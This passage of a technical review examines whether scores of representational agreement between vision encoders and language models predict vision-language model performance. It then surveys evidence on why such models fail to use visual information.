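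Veikherman and colleagues also tried to make the models use the evidence by increasing the attention, at every layer, from each text token to the image tokens on the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. The difference supports the probe, since extra attention should help more when the evidence is present. But about three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained. In those cases, either the model needed more than stronger attention to the object, or the image tokens did not hold the evidence in a form it could use.

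## How well the scores predict a finished model's performance

The main practical use of an agreement score is choosing a vision encoder. Li and colleagues needed 68 GPU-hours for a full training run and about a minute to compute a GW distance. Yang and colleagues estimated that testing ten encoders would take 3,840 GPU-hours, or about $20,000. Developers also feed a language model the features of several encoders at once, and ten encoders allow 1,023 combinations, too many to train a model on each.

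A useful score ranks the candidates in roughly the same order as their performance after full training. Three groups checked this by training a vision-language model for every candidate and comparing the benchmark results with the scores. All three used LLaVA's two training stages, but their experiments differed in most other ways.

| | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Yang, Tang and colleagues |
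|---|---|---|---|
| Score proposed | AC score | GW distance | RAVEL |
| Encoders | 15 settings | 18, with 14 in the correlation analysis | 70 |
| Language models | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B |
| Encoder in stage 2 | Frozen | Trained with the rest | Frozen |
| Benchmarks | 8, each predicted separately | 9, averaged | 11, averaged |

Each group found that its own score predicted best.

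### Results from 15 and 14 encoders

The AC score combines A, which measures captioning through a trained connector, with C, which measures how well an encoder matches points across images. Yang and colleagues fitted its six weights to their 15 settings. The fit explained 94.1% of the variance in performance on four benchmarks about picture content and 83.9% on four that they class as text-heavy.

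Because random scores reached 37% with the same fit, some of this may be noise. A standard correction for the number of weights is

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

where n is the number of results and p the number of weights, not counting the constant. It lowers the 94.1% to 90.8%. A quadratic in A alone explained 91.5%, or 90.1% after the correction. On the text-heavy benchmarks, A alone does slightly better than the AC score after the correction, at 76.3% compared with 74.9%. These data therefore give little reason to include C.

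The mix of encoders tested is a bigger problem. Six of the 15 settings use diffusion models, which are built to generate images, as encoders. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning, models with these encoders scored between 28.9% and 52.8%, while the other nine scored between 58.5% and 67.4%. Based on the published results, whether the encoder is a diffusion model explains 83.5% of the variance by itself, averaged over the same four picture benchmarks. Most of the 94% therefore reflects the difference between image generators and ordinary encoders, which most developers would notice without a score. Among the six single encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families, A correlates with MMBench at r = 0.68, but six points are too few to rule out chance.

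Yang and colleagues also simulated a developer choosing a setting. They fully trained four settings, fitted the weights to the results, and predicted the rest. The best setting was among the top three predictions 87.7% of the time, averaged over six benchmarks. That average evidently excludes MME and MMMU, the two benchmarks where the method failed. They compare the 87.7% with a 26.7% chance of including the best setting when training four at random. But a developer would still have to train the three predicted settings to find the best one, for a total of up to seven runs. Seven random runs would include the best setting 47% of the time, so the method still helps, though by less than in the published comparison.

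Li and colleagues tested GW distance on encoders that are much more alike. They left out three DINOv2 encoders and one other because they had no zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for them. The remaining 14 were all caption-trained. With Qwen2.5-7B, the correlations with average benchmark performance, ignoring sign, were:

| Score | Pearson r | Spearman rho |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | 0.46 | 0.39 |
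| RSA | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| CCA | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Mutual k-NN | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| GW distance | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Encoders that shared more neighbours with the language model tended to produce worse models, so mutual k-NN's correlation had the wrong sign. Li and colleagues regard this correlation as spurious. The gap between 0.61 and 0.18 supports their view, since a few extreme encoders can produce a high r without a consistent ranking.

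GW distance had the highest correlations, but 14 encoders are too few to show that it is better than the alternatives. The usual 95% confidence interval for its r of 0.66 runs from 0.19 to 0.88, which includes the correlations for zero-shot accuracy and RSA.

Li and colleagues also split the 18 encoders into a large and a small group and checked which encoder each score would have picked. GW distance picked the best one in all six tests, which covered two language models and a second set of connector-training data. Zero-shot accuracy picked the best one in the three tests on small encoders but not in the three on large ones. In one of those three, the encoder it picked led to an average of 64.6, compared with 66.4 for the best encoder and 60.2 for the worst. The six tests are not independent, because they reuse the same encoders and the encoders ranked similarly with Qwen and Llama. That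 similarity also fits poorly with the theory behind the score, because if the same encoders are best for every language model, much of their advantage does not come from compatibility with a particular one.

### A pool of 70 encoders

Yang, Tang and colleagues tested a far more varied pool of 70 encoders, 43 of them trained on captions. The rest are encoders trained on images alone, trained to reconstruct images or trained to imitate other encoders, and discrete tokenizers, which turn an image into entries from a fixed set of codes. Joining each encoder to three small language models gave 210 vision-language models. The researchers limited every score to the same amount of computation except the AC score, which they could not compute within that limit. The table gives Spearman's rho between each score and the models' average performance over 11 benchmarks.

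| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification by nearest neighbours | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Connector training loss | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| AC score | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Alignment probing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| RSA | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| CCA | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Mutual k-NN | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| GW distance | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RAVEL | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

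In moderate-sized pools of encoders, the earlier scores that compare images with text predicted performance better than those that use the encoder alone. This advantage disappeared as Yang, Tang and colleagues added more varied encoders. On the full pool, image classification, which involves no language model, was a better predictor than mutual k-NN for all three language models. The AC score's Pearson correlations were between 0.39 and 0.60, so it explained 15% to 36% of the variance, compared with 94% in the original fit.

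For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 26 best encoders were all trained on captions. Sorting the 70 encoders only by whether they belong to the study's caption-trained group gives a rho of 0.71 with the published results, which is higher than the rho for every score in the table except RAVEL. The common advice to use a caption-trained encoder would therefore have guided a developer better than any of the earlier scores. RAVEL's rho of 0.90 shows that it adds information beyond this grouping, but the difference between the two groups probably accounts for much of its correlation.

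### Whitening and patch matching

RAVEL is mutual k-NN with two changes to how it measures similarity. The first is stabilised whitening, which rescales the directions in which the vectors vary so that a few strong ones no longer dominate. For each space, the experimenter finds the average vector μ and the principal directions uₖ with their variances λₖ, then replaces a vector z by the numbers

z̃ₖ = uₖ · (z − μ) / √(λₖ + ε), with ε = 0.0001

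and scales the result to length 1.

An invented set of eight photographs covers every combination of dark or light, animal or vehicle, and indoors or outdoors. Each photograph's vector has a first entry of +1 or −1 for brightness and two more entries of +0.1 or −0.1 for the other contrasts. A dark cat indoors is (1, 0.1, 0.1), a light cat indoors is (−1, 0.1, 0.1) and a dark car outdoors is (1, −0.1, −0.1). The dark cat has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the car and −0.96 with the light cat. The variances are 1, 0.01 and 0.01, so whitening divides the entries by 1, 0.1 and 0.1 if the tiny ε is ignored. The three vectors become (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1). The dark cat's similarity is now −0.33 with the car and 0.33 with the light cat.

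Whitening gives every direction equal weight, including those that contain only noise, whereas Kornblith and colleagues defended CKA's practice of giving more weight to directions with more variance. Without ε, whitening would multiply a direction with a variance of 10⁻⁸ by 10,000, which would give it as much influence as any other. Adding ε lowers the factor to about 100, so the direction's influence stays negligible.

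The constant ε also prevents a failure similar to the one that affects CCA in small samples. If there are fewer items than numbers in each vector, full whitening usually makes every pair of items equally similar, so no item has a nearest neighbour. Yang, Tang and colleagues used 1,000 captions, while their language models' vectors have more than 1,000 entries, so whitening without ε would have made the caption neighbours meaningless. They found that ordinary whitening worked poorly and that most of the improvement came from adding ε. The problem does not arise for the images, because they computed the whitening directions from individual patches, and 1,000 images contain many thousands of patches.

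Whitening also improved the older scores. The table gives rho averaged over the three language models.

| Score | Original vectors | Whitened vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual k-NN | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| RSA | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| CCA | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| GW distance | 0.44 | 0.50 |

On the original vectors, mutual k-NN and RSA differ by 0.40. After whitening, they differ by 0.04, and both beat alignment probing, which averaged 0.62 and requires training. For these two scores, how the vectors were prepared mattered far more than which score was used. A low RSA in an earlier study may therefore reflect a few dominant directions in the vectors rather than a lack of shared structure.

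RAVEL also compares images patch by patch instead of averaging each image's patches into one vector. It finds the most similar patch in the second image for each patch in the first and averages these similarities. It then does the same from the second image to the first, and the mean of the two results is the image similarity. Suppose that two images have four patches each, one showing a dog. The other three show grass in one image and road in the other, and the vectors for dog, grass and road are at right angles. The averaged vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.10, while patch matching gives 0.25 because the dog patches match perfectly and the rest not at all. Captions keep a single averaged vector, since matching them token by token worked less well in a test on caption retrieval, especially for long captions.

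Mutual k-NN on averaged patches with k = 100 had an average rho of 0.19. Whitening alone raised it to 0.78, patch matching alone to 0.55, and the two together to 0.85. Patch matching therefore adds only 0.07 once the vectors are whitened.

Yang, Tang and colleagues compared these design choices using the same benchmark results that RAVEL is meant to predict, so the correlations of 0.82 to 0.90 may be somewhat optimistic for new encoders. The risk seems moderate, because varying k from 50 to 150 and ε from 0.00005 to 0.0005 changed the average rho by at most 0.021, and 500 image-caption pairs worked about as well as 5,000. The default k of 100 is a tenth of the 1,000 items, so by Koepke and colleagues' argument the score mostly reflects agreement on broad categories, which may be enough to rank encoders this varied.

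A developer who already has benchmark results for some encoders can also use them to predict how the others will perform. Yang, Tang and colleagues trained a predictor on each encoder's CKA with the encoders whose results were known, along with two measures of its agreement with the language model. Rho on the remaining encoders was 0.36 to 0.51 with eight known results, and 0.69 to 0.85 with the largest number of known results. RAVEL did about as well or better without any known results.

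### Why the studies disagree

The two studies' results for GW distance differ less than they first appear to. Its rho was 0.53 in the study that proposed it. In the larger study, it was 0.52 and 0.58 on two of the three language models and 0.23 on the third, Qwen3. Its rank among the scores changed more, since alignment probing, the AC score and image classification all predicted performance better on every language model in the larger study.

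One reason for this is that GW distance doesn't use the known image-caption pairs. Yang, Tang and colleagues examined the matchings behind the score on 2,000 COCO photographs and found that, averaged over all 210 combinations, the matching assigned only 0.77% of images mainly to their own captions. The mismatch was 1.74 times as large with the true pairs as with the best free matching. So a low GW distance mostly means that the two point clouds have similar shapes, and the shape of an encoder's cloud depends on how it was trained as well as on what it represents. This matters less in a pool of similar encoders, which share most of their training method.

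The sign of mutual k-NN's correlation with performance may also depend on which encoders are compared. Huh and colleagues found that caption-trained CLIP shares more neighbours with language models than encoders trained only on images do. In the larger study, caption-trained encoders also gave better vision-language models. Mixing the two kinds therefore produces a positive correlation, even if the score ranks the caption-trained encoders wrongly among themselves. This would explain why the correlation was negative among 14 caption-trained encoders and positive among 70 mixed ones, although neither study tested it.

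The spread of the pool affects every correlation. If a score predicts performance with a typical error of e points, and performance in the pool has a standard deviation of σ, then

r = √(1 − e²/σ²)

For equally accurate predictions with an error of 3 points, r is 0.90 when the standard deviation of the models' averages (σ) is 7 and 0.52 when it is 3.5. Qwen2.5-7B's averages ranged only from 60.2 to 66.4 in the study by Li and colleagues, while Qwen2.5-1.5B's ranged from 26.9 to 55.0 in the larger study. The wider range makes high correlations easier to reach. Even so, the older scores' correlations were lower in the larger study, so their errors must have grown faster than the spread, probably because the scores of encoders from different families aren't on a common scale.

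The procedures also differed. Li and colleagues computed GW distance from the encoder's class token, whereas the larger study computed its RAVEL score from the patch vectors. Li and colleagues also trained the encoder in stage 2, so their scores are for the encoder before that training. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

The benchmark results contain noise as well. Yang, Tang and colleagues report only one trained model per combination. With Qwen3, SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 averaged 52.6 at a resolution of 384 pixels but 39.2 at 512, and its accuracy on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, fell from 45.2% to 12.1%. With Qwen2.5, the same encoder did slightly better at 512 pixels than at 384. The drop with Qwen3 therefore looks more like a failed training run than a property of the encoder, and no score computed before training could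 have predicted it.

### What one number per encoder leaves out

A correlation describes the whole pool, and individual predictions can still be far off. For n encoders, Spearman's rho fixes the average squared error in rank:

mean squared rank error = (1 − rho)(n² − 1)/6

With 70 encoders and a rho of 0.85, the root-mean-square error in predicted rank is about 11 places, compared with about 29 for a random ordering. RAVEL can therefore narrow 70 encoders to a short list, but a difference of a few places between two candidates means little. The finished models can also be too close to rank. With SmolLM2, the best encoder averaged 45.93 and the second best 45.86, a gap well within the sampling error of benchmarks with at most 1,000 questions each.

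A score that predicts a model's average over benchmarks is to a large extent predicting caption quality. Two of the 11 benchmarks in the larger study measure captioning with CIDEr, which is not a percentage and varies much more than the accuracy scores. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best and worst encoders differ by 28.0 points on average, and the two captioning benchmarks account for 43% of that difference. ScienceQA and MMMU, which test school science and college-level subjects, together account for 3%.

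Two encoders with almost the same average can also suit very different uses. The table compares two that rank next to each other for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Benchmark | MetaCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 | 44.7 | 44.4 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 25.1 | 10.7 |
| MMBench (perception and reasoning) | 62.6 | 56.0 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 79.0 | 88.8 |
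| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 61.1 | 68.5 |

MetaCLIP is the better choice here for a tool that reads signs and labels, while DINOv2 is better if the main goal is to avoid describing objects that aren't in the image. A single score per encoder can't reflect this difference because it gives the same ranking for both uses.

On some benchmarks, accuracy varies so little that an encoder score has almost nothing to predict. Across the 15 settings Yang and colleagues tested, MMMU accuracy ranged only from 32.4% to 37.2%, while MMBench accuracy ranged from 28.9% to 67.4%. They describe MMMU as mainly a test of the language model.

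Performance also varies within a single model, depending on what the image shows. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Boundaries of Vision Prior Knowledge in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured how well an encoder recognises a particular thing, such as a species or a building. They used the encoder and its paired text encoder to rank all the candidate names by how well they matched a photograph of the thing, then recorded the rank of the correct name, with 1 being the best match.

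They then built nine vision-language models from three encoders and three language models and asked them questions about the things in the photographs. To isolate the encoder's effect, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly when given the thing's name instead of the image, and dropped any that it could answer without either. With the CLIP encoder and Vicuna, accuracy was 87% lower for things that the encoder ranked below position 3,000 than for those in the first 500. The drop was 100% with Llama 3.1 and 21% with Qwen2.5. With the SigLIP encoder, the drop was about 50% for all three language models.

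Fine-tuning the language model on questions about the same objects didn't reliably help with the poorly recognised ones, and some models got worse. An encoder can therefore rank first in a pool by any of the scores and still give a model that fails on the objects a developer cares about. The developer has to test the model on those objects directly to find out.

### Training a language model towards a vision model

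All the evidence so far is correlational. Better encoders may both agree more with language models and produce better vision-language models, without the agreement causing the improvement. Gan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models*, raised agreement directly and measured what happened. They trained language models on

loss = next-word loss + λ(1 − S)

where S is the agreement, such as CKA, between the language model's representations of captions and a frozen vision model's representations of the matching images. The constant λ sets how much agreement counts compared with predicting the next word. After training, they discarded the vision model and tested the language model on text alone.

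For GPT-2, a small language model trained from scratch, the CKA version raised average accuracy on six text benchmarks by 1.2 points over five runs. The experiments also covered seven larger models, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each fine-tuned and tested on six benchmarks. The CKA version did better than ordinary fine-tuning in 37 of those 42 comparisons and worse in 5, with an average gain of about half a point. The largest gain was 2.1 points on the mathematics test GSM8K.

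In a control experiment, aligning the language model with a trained vision encoder helped more than aligning it with one that had random weights. The gain therefore did not come only from the extra term in the loss, which supports the idea that the images contributed something. The larger DINOv2 encoders, though stronger vision models, were not consistently better targets than the smaller ones.

Gan and colleagues also report that agreement and accuracy correlated at more than 0.95 across GPT-2's training checkpoints, and they suggest that the score can therefore predict performance. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other. Here, the training objective raised agreement from 0.79 to 0.86, while accuracy improved as the model learned from more text. The comparison with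 ordinary fine-tuning is much better evidence, because both versions had the same training apart from the alignment term.

The experiment does not settle the encoder-selection question, because none of the benchmarks included an image. A language model that agrees more with DINOv2 may or may not be easier to connect to it. A direct test would connect the same encoder to two copies of a language model, one trained with the alignment term and one without, and compare their answers about images.

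## High agreement as evidence that a model understands images

An encoder can rank near the top of its pool and still give a model that miscounts the legs of a chicken. Whether such a model understands images depends on what "understands" means, so it helps to replace the word with abilities that an experimenter can test:

- naming a thing that never appeared together with its name in the connector's training, although the encoder recognises the thing and the language model knows the word;
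- telling apart two images that look alike but differ in a detail that matters;
- counting what a picture shows when it contradicts expectation, as with a three-legged chicken;
- using what the encoder registers, so that the answer changes when the relevant part of the picture changes.

If image and text representations had the same structure, a connector between the vision encoder and the language model that was trained on some concepts would also work for others, and visual details would reach the language model in a form it already handles. Gideoni and colleagues argue that the structures differ and that this mismatch causes many of the failures of vision-language models. They support this with an argument from linear algebra, an experiment that withholds concepts from training, and a comparison of 37 models.

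### Can one matrix translate every concept?

Gideoni and colleagues give each concept one image vector and one text vector. The image vector for "king", for example, is the average over many pictures of kings. They ask when a single matrix T can map every concept's image vector v exactly to its text vector w.

Such a matrix exists if any two concepts have the same dot product in both spaces, and the map then preserves all distances. If even one dot product differs, no distance-preserving map exists. CKA measures how far two spaces are from this condition. If K̂ and L̂ are the centred similarity tables, each divided by its overall size, then

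‖K̂ − L̂‖² = 2(1 − CKA)

A CKA of 1 means the tables are identical up to scale. The four photographs' CKA of 0.82 corresponds to a squared difference of 0.36.

Image and caption similarities differ in practice. Gideoni and colleagues compared DINOv3's vectors for COCO photographs with a small text model's vectors for the captions. Two city scenes, one with a caption about red buses and the other with a caption about a spire at night, had a cosine similarity of 0.96 as images but 0.44 as captions. Two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06 as images but 0.97 as captions. For about 2% of pairs, the two similarities differed by more than 0.4.

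Over the whole set, the root-mean-square difference between image and caption similarities was 3.3 times the difference between two text models, while two vision models differed by only 1.3 times that baseline. Gideoni and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the modalities, but that reading is weakened by the same comparison, in which DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, both vision models, differed by 10.9 times the baseline. Raw cosine similarities depend heavily on any component that all of a model's vectors share, and CKA removes this component by centring. In both the baseline text pair and the vision pair that scored 1.3, one model is a smaller version of the other, so these low figures overstate how well two models of the same kind usually agree.

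Different similarities rule out only the maps that preserve distances, and a connector is free to stretch and skew. For linear maps in general, the exact condition concerns weighted sums. T exists if and only if, for every set of weights aᵢ,

Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ = 0 implies Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ = 0

If the image vector for "zebra" equals the sum of the image vectors for "horse" and "stripes", the same must hold for the text vectors. Analogies such as king − queen = man − woman are a special case.

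Having the same analogies in both spaces is not enough, as a small example from the paper shows:

| Concept | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First space | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second space | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | (4, 2) |

A − B equals C − D in both spaces. But D is four times A in the first space, so a linear map that sends A to (1, 1) must send D to (4, 4), while D's position in the second space is (4, 2). The second number stands for information that the first space lacks, such as the lighting in a photograph. A linear map does work in the opposite direction, because deleting the second number sends every concept to the right place.

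To test for analogies in real models, Gideoni and colleagues downloaded five to ten pictures for each of 746 concepts and took 15,455 analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D" from a standard word test. They computed B − A + C and checked whether D was among the ten nearest concepts. Every text model succeeded more than 75% of the time, and every vision model less than 45%. They conclude that no linear map can preserve all the concepts.

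That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The missing analogies hold among words but not among images, which, by the condition above, rules out an exact map from text to images. But a connector maps images to text, and it could discard whatever breaks the analogies. Also, vision encoders commonly use vectors of 768 numbers, in which 746 concepts can be linearly independent. If they are, an exact map from images to text exists whatever the text vectors are, as it did when Smith and colleagues stitched unrelated networks together, so a test on new concepts is more informative.

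Part of the argument does not depend on linear maps. Pictures and captions contain different information, as Huh and colleagues had noted. The caption "green" for a plain green picture does not give the shade, and no connector can recover it from the word. Gideoni and colleagues expect such differences to persist at any scale, because they come from the data. This is a good argument against perfect agreement, but it does not rule out partial agreement, which they accept. The larger vision models they tested also did somewhat better on the analogies.

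### Concepts missing from the paired data

For the practical test, Gideoni and colleagues trained vision-language models on image-text data from which they had removed a few concepts, such as zebras, pizzas and umbrellas. Because the CLIP encoder in the standard LLaVA has already learned from captions, they replaced it with an encoder trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. Every removed concept was an ImageNet class, so the encoder could recognise it. The language model also knew the words, and after training it could still answer questions such as "What is a horse-like animal with black and white stripes?"

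The researchers filtered the data by name and by image, using CLIP to find pictures that probably contained the concept. They then showed each model about 100 images per concept. A model that writes text succeeded if its description included the concept's name.

| Model | Concepts removed | Full data |
|---|---|---|
| Small retrieval model, 210 million parameters | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small captioning model, 210 million parameters | 1.2% | 84.0% |
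| LLaVA-1.5-7B with the ImageNet encoder | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The result for the 7B model covers 15 concepts, five missed by each of three separately trained models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 11.9% to 32.8%. More flexible connectors did not help the small captioning model, which detected 2.0% with a multi-layer network and 2.2% with an attention module.

Larger models may generalise better, but some of the 21.5% accuracy probably comes from leaks in the filter. In an early run, about 20 image-text pairs with the spelling "tooth brush" got through, and the model then detected toothbrushes much more often. A stricter image filter roughly halved the accuracy. Lucky guesses explain less of it. A long description of a bathroom might mention a toothbrush even if the picture doesn't show one, but accuracy was still 19.6% when the model had to name only the main object in a few words.

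The scoring also hides partial success because it counts only exact names. The LLaVA model described one zebra as a black and white striped giraffe and one pizza as a large round pie with a crust, and both answers counted as complete failures. The connector had evidently passed on stripes and shape, and the language model used the nearest name that its image training had covered.

In this experiment, the model that detected 21.5% and the model that detected 87.3% started from the same encoder and the same language model, so mutual k-NN, CKA or any other agreement score computed before the encoder was joined to the language model would be identical for both. Such a score can't show which concepts the connector will cover.

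Gideoni and colleagues regard this experiment as their one causal result because their theory predicted the failure that occurred. But the experiment did not vary agreement, so all of its models could have failed because a connector learns most names one at a time and agreement has little effect. A stronger test would remove the same concepts for many encoders and check whether those with higher agreement recover more of them.

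### Agreement and failures in 37 models

Their third piece of evidence does vary agreement. Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in the vision encoder. All the encoders had the same architecture, so differences in width and depth could not inflate the scores. They measured agreement with mutual k-NN and tested the models on four benchmarks of known weaknesses:

- Winoground asks a model to match images with captions that are similar in wording but different in meaning.
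- VLMBias asks it to count parts of altered objects, such as the chicken's legs.
- VLMBlind has simple geometric tasks, such as whether two circles overlap or where a line on a simplified subway map leads.
- MMVP uses pairs of images that CLIP represents as similar and other encoders represent as different.

Models with higher agreement tended to do better on all four benchmarks. On two further benchmarks, Bongard (visual puzzles about sets of shapes) and OmniSpatial (spatial reasoning), the correlation was close to zero. Gideoni and colleagues included these two as a control, because if some encoders were better at everything, agreement should also have correlated with reasoning.

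The control works only if the models' reasoning scores vary enough for a correlation to appear. Both sets are hard for models of this size, and if all 37 scored near chance, even a perfect measure of encoder quality would show no correlation. The choice of encoders is another concern, because only 11 were standard pretrained models. The other 26 were fine-tuned versions, many of them for narrow tasks such as detecting watermarks, closed eyes or faked photographs. Narrow fine-tuning can reduce an encoder's general knowledge, which would lower both its agreement with a language model and its benchmark results. The 11 standard models also include both caption-trained and image-only encoders, and that difference accounted for much of the correlation in the pool of 70 encoders.

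The positive correlation between mutual k-NN and results on MMVP and VLMBias is also surprising. The score mostly reflects broad categories, as Koepke and colleagues argue, and an encoder can place a three-legged chicken among other chickens without representing the third leg. The correlation therefore suggests that encoders with high agreement also tend to have some other quality that the score does not measure directly.

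Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that repairing the mismatch removes the failures, and they describe most of their evidence as circumstantial. An earlier version of the work, *Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities*, reports that neither step-by-step reasoning nor worked examples in the prompt removed the failures.

### Why agreement still counts for something

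A high score is evidence of an ability if it occurs more often in models that have the ability than in models that lack it. Suppose half the encoders in a varied pool preserve fine detail, and 80% of those score high, compared with 40% of the rest. A high score then raises the probability that an encoder preserves detail from 50% to 67%. In a pool of similar encoders, the rates might be 80% and 75%, and a high score would raise the probability only to 52%. The 37 models are reason to think the score is informative in varied pools.

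Similarly, in Herbst and colleagues' text-only tests, agreement with a vision model was associated with science knowledge but not significantly with arithmetic. Knowing what things are and how they relate is a substantial part of understanding a picture. In Merullo and colleagues' study, a language model that had never trained on images wrote captions for new photographs, which also suggests that text-only models have some of this knowledge.

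Even a network that learned words by acting can agree with language models. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained an agent in a simulated grid world to follow 108 instructions, such as "go to the red ball", by imitating demonstrations. Its word vectors carried no meaning at the start, so any meaning they gained came from the training on actions. The agent's instruction vectors matched those of LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and the image-caption model BLIP with a precision of 0.70 to 0.73 among the 15 nearest items, nearly as high as the precision between language models. Agreement with CLIP and with BERT, an older text model, was clearly weaker.

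Milano and Nolfi attribute this to a shared semantic structure, but part of the match may come from the sentences themselves. Every model read the same sentences, which combine six verb phrases, six colours and three objects, so sentences with words in common would be close in any reasonable space. The measure is also coarse, since fifteen is 14% of the 108 sentences. The study compares only text vectors, so it is evidence about shared meaning but only indirect evidence about images.

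### What the encoder registers and the answer omits

A model can also fail when its encoder captures the visual information a task requires. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with their own encoders on six tasks that require no outside knowledge. They joined each of four encoders (DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and an ImageNet classifier) to Vicuna without changing the encoder's weights, so the encoder inside the model was identical to the one they tested alone.

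They read answers directly from the encoder by simple rules. In the matching tasks, one image has a marked point and a second image has four candidates, and the rule picks the candidate whose patch vector is most similar. For depth, they trained a small network on top of the encoder to estimate distance. The full model answered the same questions in words, once with the picture and once with a blank image. Averaged over the four encoders, the published accuracies (%) are:

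| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is nearer | 86 | 64 | 61 |
| Same point under new light or viewpoint | 68 | 22 | 24 |
| Same part on a different object | 43 | 28 | 31 |
| Part with the same function | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Which image has the same art style | 73 | 51 | 44 |
| Which image shows a different object | 54 | 32 | 31 |

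Giving the full model the picture changed its accuracy by at most 4 points in five of the six tasks, and by 7 points in the sixth, art style. DINOv2 was the best encoder in five tasks, but the full model built on it was not the best in any.

The comparison favours the encoder somewhat, because the experimenter's rule already contains the method for solving the task and the location of each candidate point, whereas the full model has to work out both from the question and the labels in the picture. To find where the loss occurs, Fu and colleagues applied the same rules to the image tokens after the connector and in each layer of the language model. The information was largely intact, apart from some sharp drops in the last layer. They also added up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt and tuned them on 1,000 examples, which helped only a little. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the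 connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with the same number of trainable parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

This result is some evidence against the idea that failures come from a mismatch between the encoder and the language model. If the image tokens were only in the wrong form, retraining the connector should have worked well. However, information that a cosine similarity can extract may not be in a form that Vicuna's layers can use, and adapting the language model to unfamiliar tokens can also repair a mismatch. These experiments cannot easily separate the two explanations. Both imply that agreement computed on the encoder's output cannot show whether the language model will use that output.

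Later work supports the finding that much of the lost information is recoverable. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the attention in a model's deeper layers to find the image regions that contained the evidence, then masked the input so that those regions stood out. This improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without training. The result agrees with Veikherman and colleagues' work, in which a probe recovered the right answer from the image tokens for most of the errors made by two models.

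*DepthLM* fine-tuned vision-language models to estimate the distance of single points, using ordinary text answers and without changing the architecture, and matched the accuracy of specialised vision models. It identifies two obstacles. The model failed to identify which pixel a question referred to, and the same distance looks different through different cameras. The first obstacle may also explain part of the gap in Fu and colleagues' matching tasks, where the model has to connect the letters A to D with dots in a picture.

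A vision-language model can also fail to use facts that its language model knows. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) describes a LLaVA model that knows facts about Stonehenge when the question names it but fails to recall them from a photograph. Across the study, replacing the name with a picture halved the models' ability to recall facts. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues explain that the model must first work out what the picture shows and then retrieve the fact about it. If the first step finishes only in the later layers, the layers that would normally retrieve the fact have already run. High agreement could make the first step easier, but the score does not show when in the network that step happens.

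### Answers that come from language priors

When a model does not use the picture, its answer most likely comes from the language model's expectations, which researchers call language priors. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the models chose each answer letter about as often with a blank picture as with the real one. This explains how accuracy on a four-way choice could be 16%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A fixed preference for certain letters scores below chance when those letters are wrong more often than the others.

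A model can score well on an ordinary benchmark by relying on prior knowledge instead of the images. On a counting test with 90 normal animals and 10 altered ones, a model that ignored the pictures and answered from general knowledge would get 90%. The same model would get 0% if the test instead paired each altered picture with its original and gave credit only when both answers were right.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) applies this kind of test to classic optical illusions, whose correct answers are well known, for instance that two lines are equal in length although they look different. The study altered the images so that the correct answer changed. Many models kept their original response, so a high score on the standard illusions may reflect memorised answers. The study lists several possible causes, including language priors, low image resolution, and training that never rewards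 a model for changing its answer when the picture changes.

*Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, Gemma 3 and three sizes of Qwen3-VL with 25%, 50% or 75% of the image tokens deleted at random before they entered the language model. Accuracy on a widely used hallucination benchmark, which checks whether models report things that are not in the picture, fell only slightly even when a large share of the tokens was missing.

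This could mean that the models were answering from priors or that the remaining tokens were sufficient. Removal tests on LLaVA-1.5 have shown that image tokens overlap heavily in content, so a quarter of them may be enough to tell whether a picture contains a dog. A blank image is a cleaner control because it removes all the visual evidence. If models do nearly as well on a benchmark without seeing the images, the benchmark cannot show whether an encoder with high agreement gives better vision, because hardly any of the score depends on vision.

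### Where the best models stand

Most of the experiments above used mid-sized open models, several built on language models from 2023. The strongest current models are much better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 elementary questions, some with images. The questions come in families of four close variants. In one family, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

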